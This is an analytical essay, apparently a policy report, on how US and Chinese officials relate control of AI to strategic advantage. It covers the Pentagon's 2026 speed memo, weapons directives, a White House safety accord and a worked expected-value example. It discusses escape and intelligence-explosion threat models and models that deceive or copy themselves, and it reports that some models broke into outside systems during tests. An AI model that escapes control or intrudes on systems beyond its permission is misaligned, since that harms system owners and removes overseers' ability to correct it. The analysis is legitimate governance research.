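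*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares public statements by experts and officials in the two countries about the most extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find further terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials and by academics who advise them, and searched for US statements in a similar way.

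They found concern in both countries about AGI, an intelligence explosion and systems that escape human control. In one paper, Peking University scientists called catastrophe the "default result" of such an explosion. The main difference was that Chinese texts also covered output that violates "core socialist values". TC260's requirements for generative AI cover both concerns. Providers are to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content.

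The study shows that these worries existed in both countries, but not how common they were, because Wasil and Durgin collected only statements that acknowledged the risks. They describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive. Bengio, whom they count as an American voice, works in Montreal and was testifying to the US Senate. The study is also out of date, since they wrote that China had not announced plans for a safety institute. They left competition between the two countries to future research, which is the study's main gap on the link between control and advantage. Searches for the Chinese scholars' work found no newer comparison, but they were not designed to find one.

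### Whether an uncontrolled lead is worth having

The same searches combined the scholars' names with 失控 ("loss of control") or 安全 ("safety" or "security"). They found no Chinese essay from 2025 or 2026 arguing that a lead in AI is worthless or dangerous to a country that cannot control its systems. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover China's strategic studies journals, where such an essay would be most likely to appear.

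Zeng's warning about superintelligence could easily be extended to make this argument. He comes close when he says that a country might create the first superintelligence on its own but would need international cooperation to make it safe for everyone. However, the danger he describes is to humanity rather than to the leading country. Singer and colleagues come nearer to the strategic point. They note that a serious failure could happen first in a Chinese laboratory and that Chinese leaders may worry more about risks that arise at home.

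In November 2026, the party journal *Qiushi* also warned that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to be only a very capable tool would still see a lead in it as an advantage, even without assured control.

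The scholars may also have a reason to avoid the strategic argument, because they want countries to share their best safety methods. That argument would appeal to Beijing's self-interest, but a government that believed control was the key to winning would probably keep those methods secret.

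## American official texts on control and AI dominance

The most direct American statement that speed matters more than control is in a Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Other American officials have made human control a condition for using AI weapons, and a few have argued that the country will lose ground to its rivals if it cannot trust its AI. Most of their texts are older than the memo or are not binding.

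### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth issued the memo with two other memos and gave a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Department of War (2026) addressed it to the senior leaders and commanders who have to carry it out. It starts from Trump's policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. Hegseth then argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "therefore speed wins", which makes speed rather than control the condition of advantage.

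Hegseth therefore orders that the newest AI models reach soldiers within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials must report each month on "deployment velocity" for seven flagship projects, one of which develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also asks for measures of how much people use the systems and how much the systems help the mission, but not of how often a system does something its operators didn't want.

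Hegseth's wording on testing is ambiguous. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" several things, including "test and evaluation and certification", which may mean removing whatever delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself as a blocker. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute.

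Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, put the same idea more simply in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the American National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) report that Michael thinks the department has used too little AI in the past.

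Hegseth does not discuss human control of AI anywhere in the memo. He mentions classified annexes, which may cover it.

### What "alignment" could mean

Hegseth does not define "alignment" either. If he meant it in the technical sense, whether a system pursues the goals people intend, he was accepting that soldiers would sometimes get AI that does something other than what they asked. He would still be treating misalignment as a risk, but a smaller one than delay.

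Later in the memo, Hegseth attacks some of what AI companies do in the name of alignment. He bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and links such tuning to diversity programmes. By "imperfect alignment" he probably didn't mean models that lack the values their makers tried to instil, because he wants less of this tuning and would hardly call a shortage of it a risk.

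By "imperfect alignment" he may also have meant bureaucratic disagreement, and that offices should not wait until everyone agrees. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to say that his own order follows the White House's AI Action Plan, and "aligns" to say that department guidance must follow the memo. The paragraph containing the phrase is about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates. The technical meaning still seems more likely in an AI strategy, but the sentence is weaker evidence about control than its frequent quotation suggests. The orders on speed are better evidence because they do not depend on the meaning of one word.

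"Alignment" is about as ambiguous in American usage as 可控 ("controllable") is in Chinese. In the Action Plan, the White House uses the word in yet another sense, asking a government testing centre to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

Hegseth objects to usage limits because of who holds control. He wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. A developer might forbid customers to let its model choose targets without human approval because it considers the model too unreliable. Under Hegseth's rule, the Pentagon would not accept that limit if the law allowed the use. It would gain control over its supplier but lose a safeguard against the model's mistakes. The Chinese demand for 自主可控 ("indigenous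 and controllable") technology has a similar purpose, although Beijing worries about foreign suppliers.

### Human control in weapons policy

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, the last of which is that AI should be "governable". Engineers must design a system to do its intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle covers both parts of the Tsinghua glossary's definition, the intended objectives and the ability to intervene.

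The principle covers all of the department's AI, including office software. It does not specify how quickly a shutdown has to work or who may order it. The Pentagon also did not connect the principle with winning a war.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek operator input.

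Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, before development starts and again before the weapons go into service. This makes control a condition of use and partly of development.

The directive is looser than people often assume. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" judgment may mean that a commander decides where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version used "loss of control" in the cybersecurity sense, to mean unauthorised people taking over a weapon.

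The directive conflicts with the January 2026 memo on speed. The realistic tests and two rounds of approval it requires are slow, and Hegseth wants feedback from the field "within days not years". Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, his new board could apparently waive parts of it.

### Arguments that control helps the United States win

Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, comes closest to making control a condition of advantage. Biden warned that the country risked losing ground to strategic competitors unless the government acted with "responsible speed", both in using AI and in making American AI safe, secure and trustworthy. The warning refers to rivals and connects safety with the country's position relative to them, so it belongs in the top grade. But it requires speed as well as safety, and "safe, secure and trustworthy"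 covers much more than the ability to direct or stop a machine.

Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, explained the reasoning in a speech on the same day. He said that security and trustworthiness would help the government move faster because "uncertainty breeds caution". He argued that people who doubt whether a system is safe and reliable are slower to try and adopt it, and he did not think the country could accept that delay in the current strategic situation. Ding Xuexiang made a similar argument three months later with his brakes comparison but, unlike Sullivan, did not tie it to competition.

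A framework issued with Biden's memorandum made some of this a condition of agencies' use of AI. It forbade uses that removed people from decisions critical to starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. It also required minimum safeguards, including testing and human oversight, for a list of "high-impact" uses, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these safeguards.

The *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, made this argument in 2021, before the Biden administration's memorandum. It warned that if AI regularly fails to work as designed or behaves unpredictably with serious consequences, leaders will not adopt it, operators will not use it, Congress will not fund it and the public will not support it. The point about leaders and operators resembles the reasoning in Chinese military journals about soldiers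 who distrust AI. An American programme must also satisfy Congress and the public, even if its soldiers trust the technology.

The Trump administration made a more modest version of the argument in its Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race". In the introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House expects whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain military benefits. The first recommendation is to remove regulations. The White House writes that America must leave its private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep its leadership. The administration therefore also ties AI advantage to a condition, in this case freedom from regulatory control.

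But the White House also says in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model hard to predict, which "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and in other life-or-death work. The White House expects the country to be "better able" to make full use of AI in national security "if we make fundamental breakthroughs" in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to confuse a model.

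LawAI, an American institute for AI law, read the passage as recognition that the military needs interpretability. Breaking Defense thought the problem was wider, because unpredictable AI is arguably hard to trust even when less is at stake.

This is a conditional sentence about military use, in a plan about winning a race, and it gives a mechanism, which most official sentences on control do not. But it does not make control a condition of advantage. "Challenging" and "better able" describe a handicap, and the passage is mainly about predicting what AI will do. Prediction is different from control, since an operator may be able to switch off a model at once without being able to predict what it would have done next. The White House recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and an event at which academics try to find faults in AI systems, but it does not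 suggest holding back models whose behaviour is hard to predict.

The White House attributes slow AI adoption to distrust, complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", which implies that too few rules can slow adoption as well as too many. It proposes a "try-first" culture, in which companies test tools quickly in regulatory sandboxes while the government helps to develop standards.

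Hegseth cites the Action Plan as a basis for his memo but omits its concerns about models that nobody can explain. He writes that the best models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, this handicap will shrink without any delay. The Action Plan calls for breakthroughs, which suggests less certainty.

### Which texts remain in force

| Text | Position on control | Status in late 2026 |
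|---|---|---|
| "Governable" principle, 2020 | People can deactivate AI that misbehaves | Presumably in force; open to revision under the 2026 memo |
| Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | Weapons need testing and human judgment | Presumably in force; department policy, not statute |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Safety and speed both protect the American position | Uncertain |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Better understanding would make AI more useful in defence | Current, but not binding |
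| Pentagon memo, January 2026 | Delay is riskier than imperfect alignment | Binding within the department |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies should monitor and audit their models | Voluntary |

Hegseth did not name the 2020 principles or the weapons directive in his memo, so he did not explicitly repeal either, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" seems aimed mainly at ideas about fairness. Nothing he ordered contradicts a rule that people must be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, and officials could keep such a rule while shortening the tests that show whether deactivation works.

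Agencies may no longer follow Biden's memorandum. It grew out of his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Trump's replacement order directed officials to review what the government had done under the old one, including the memorandum, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance. The Action Plan is current policy, but McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes its goals as nonbinding.

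The documents that argue best for control therefore bind officials least. The main exception is the weapons directive, which justifies control as a way to prevent unintended attacks, not to gain an advantage.

### The White House accord and Trump on guardrails

The administration began paying more attention to dangerous models in 2026, mostly because of what the models could do to computer networks. In June, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

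The Center for American Progress reports that in the same month, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access. In practice, this was a severe condition on their use. But Mythos had caused alarm because it was so good at hacking, and the government was worried about what customers might do with it. That worry would remain even if Anthropic had complete control over the model.

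By September several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
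2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An outside auditor checks the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

Here "alignment" is something companies monitor in a model, so the word can hardly mean agreement between offices. Nine months after Hegseth called alignment risks the smaller ones, Trump signed a document asking companies to watch for them.

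The accord still does not make control a condition of use. The layers are meant to find and fix problems, but the signatories did not agree to withhold a model that an auditor considers uncontrollable. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had just called for a slowdown, called the accord only "a start".

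Two weeks later, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by the White House and leading AI companies. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as voluntary and a path toward a standard for self-regulation. Reuters reported that the White House set deadlines for the signatories in early December. The companies are to have safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

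The companies' own reason for safety is trust. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they wrote that each company is responsible for developing its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the signing that safety "is how trust is earned". A company that loses its customers' trust loses sales, so safety could be a condition of commercial advantage. But the companies do not extend the argument to America's position against China.

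In early November, Trump said of limits on AI, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they do not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Staying competitive is therefore his condition for accepting control. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

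Trump, in his remarks, treats safety as a burden that the country can accept up to a point. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests counting it as part of success. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote him asking what would happen if people judged AI as they judge airlines, by whether the planes are on time and have not crashed.

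### Loss of control in American strategy papers

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, took up the same problem in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a paper for the think tank CNAS. He examines what happens when many armed forces pursue technological superiority at once, and argues that superiority is not the same as security. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with other countries' systems in ways that nobody can test beforehand. A country may lead in all these technologies and still suffer from accidents, misread signals and sabotage.

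Danzig also doubts that keeping people in the decision loop will prevent this, because they depend on information from the same machines. Even a careful American programme may not keep Americans safe, since an AI system or pathogen that another country releases by accident may spread to the United States. He therefore recommends shared reporting systems and joint contingency plans, even with opponents.

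*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is closer to a theory of the race. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who had chaired the congressional commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if a country rushed to build AI far more capable than people, its rivals would expect that it could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Either way, they would have a reason to stop the project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing data centres.

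Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state needs control for its lead to be useful, but control is not enough, because a well-controlled project might provoke an attack just as a reckless one would. The standoff's weak point is that rivals have to detect the project in time and agree on what counts as too dangerous. A government that expected sabotage would also have good reason to hide its work, which would make joint safety measures harder.

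The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, has turned part of this into advice for Washington. It wants the United States to deter rivals from "destabilizing AI projects" by collecting better intelligence and developing offensive cyber capabilities. Rivals could apply the same reasoning to an American project run on Hegseth's timetable.

AI companies also discuss the two subjects together. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, begins by claiming that countries which "successfully harness" AI will shape the century. It then lists autonomy and alignment among the national security concerns that AI raises, and reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. "Harness" usually just means "use" in this kind of prose, though it could imply control.

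### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what someone has to believe to agree with Hegseth. A careful programme has a 0.4 chance of taking the lead over a rival and, if it leads, a 0.95 chance of keeping its AI under control. A fast programme has a 0.7 chance of leading and, if it leads, a 0.6 chance of control. A controlled lead is worth 1 and, for now, not leading is worth 0.

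| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled lead | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Uncontrolled lead | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| No lead | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expected value if an uncontrolled lead is worth 0 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Expected value if an uncontrolled lead costs 1 | 0.38 − 0.02 = 0.36 | 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 |

If an uncontrolled lead is worthless but harmless, the fast programme scores higher, 0.42 to 0.38, because it produces a controlled lead slightly more often. A government could therefore agree that a lead has no value without control and still choose speed. If an uncontrolled lead does as much harm as a controlled one does good, the careful programme scores much higher, 0.36 to 0.14. The two programmes score the same when an uncontrolled lead does about 15% as much harm as a controlled one does good, so even a fairly small harm is enough to favour care,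 as long as falling behind does no harm.

But American officials think falling behind would be very harmful. Let *c* be the harm from an uncontrolled lead and *r* the harm from a rival's lead, and assume the rival leads whenever the United States does not. The careful programme is then worth 0.38 − 0.02*c* − 0.6*r*, and the fast one 0.42 − 0.28*c* − 0.3*r*. The careful programme is better only if 0.26*c* is greater than 0.04 + 0.3*r*.

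If *c*, the harm from an uncontrolled American lead, is 1, the fast programme is better when *r*, the harm from a rival's lead, is more than about 0.73. If *r* is 1, the careful programme is better only when *c* is more than about 1.31. If "alignment" is meant in the technical sense, Hegseth is in effect saying that *r* is large compared with *c*. Someone who thinks that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would set *c* at 10 or much higher. With *c* at 10, the careful programme is better unless *r* is more than about 8.5.

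The rival may lose control too, so *r* is partly the same danger as *c*. If the rival also has a 0.6 chance of keeping control when it leads, the chance that either side ends up with an uncontrolled lead is 0.40 if the United States goes fast (0.28 + 0.12) and 0.26 if it is careful (0.02 + 0.24). Care still helps, but less than in the first table. Danzig makes this point about accidents in other countries.

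The example also assumes that control only slows a programme down. Sullivan and the congressional commission argued that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. If this effect raised the careful programme's chance of leading from 0.40 to 0.45, that programme would win by 0.43 to 0.42 even with *c* and *r* at zero.

The example also fixes the probabilities, although a rival that sees the United States hurrying would probably hurry as well, and the two governments might instead agree to slow down. It leaves out partial control and the possibility that a system escapes from a programme in second place. Nobody can estimate the chance of control precisely enough to settle the close cases. If the fast programme's chance is 0.54 instead of 0.60, it is no longer the better choice, even when an uncontrolled lead does no harm.
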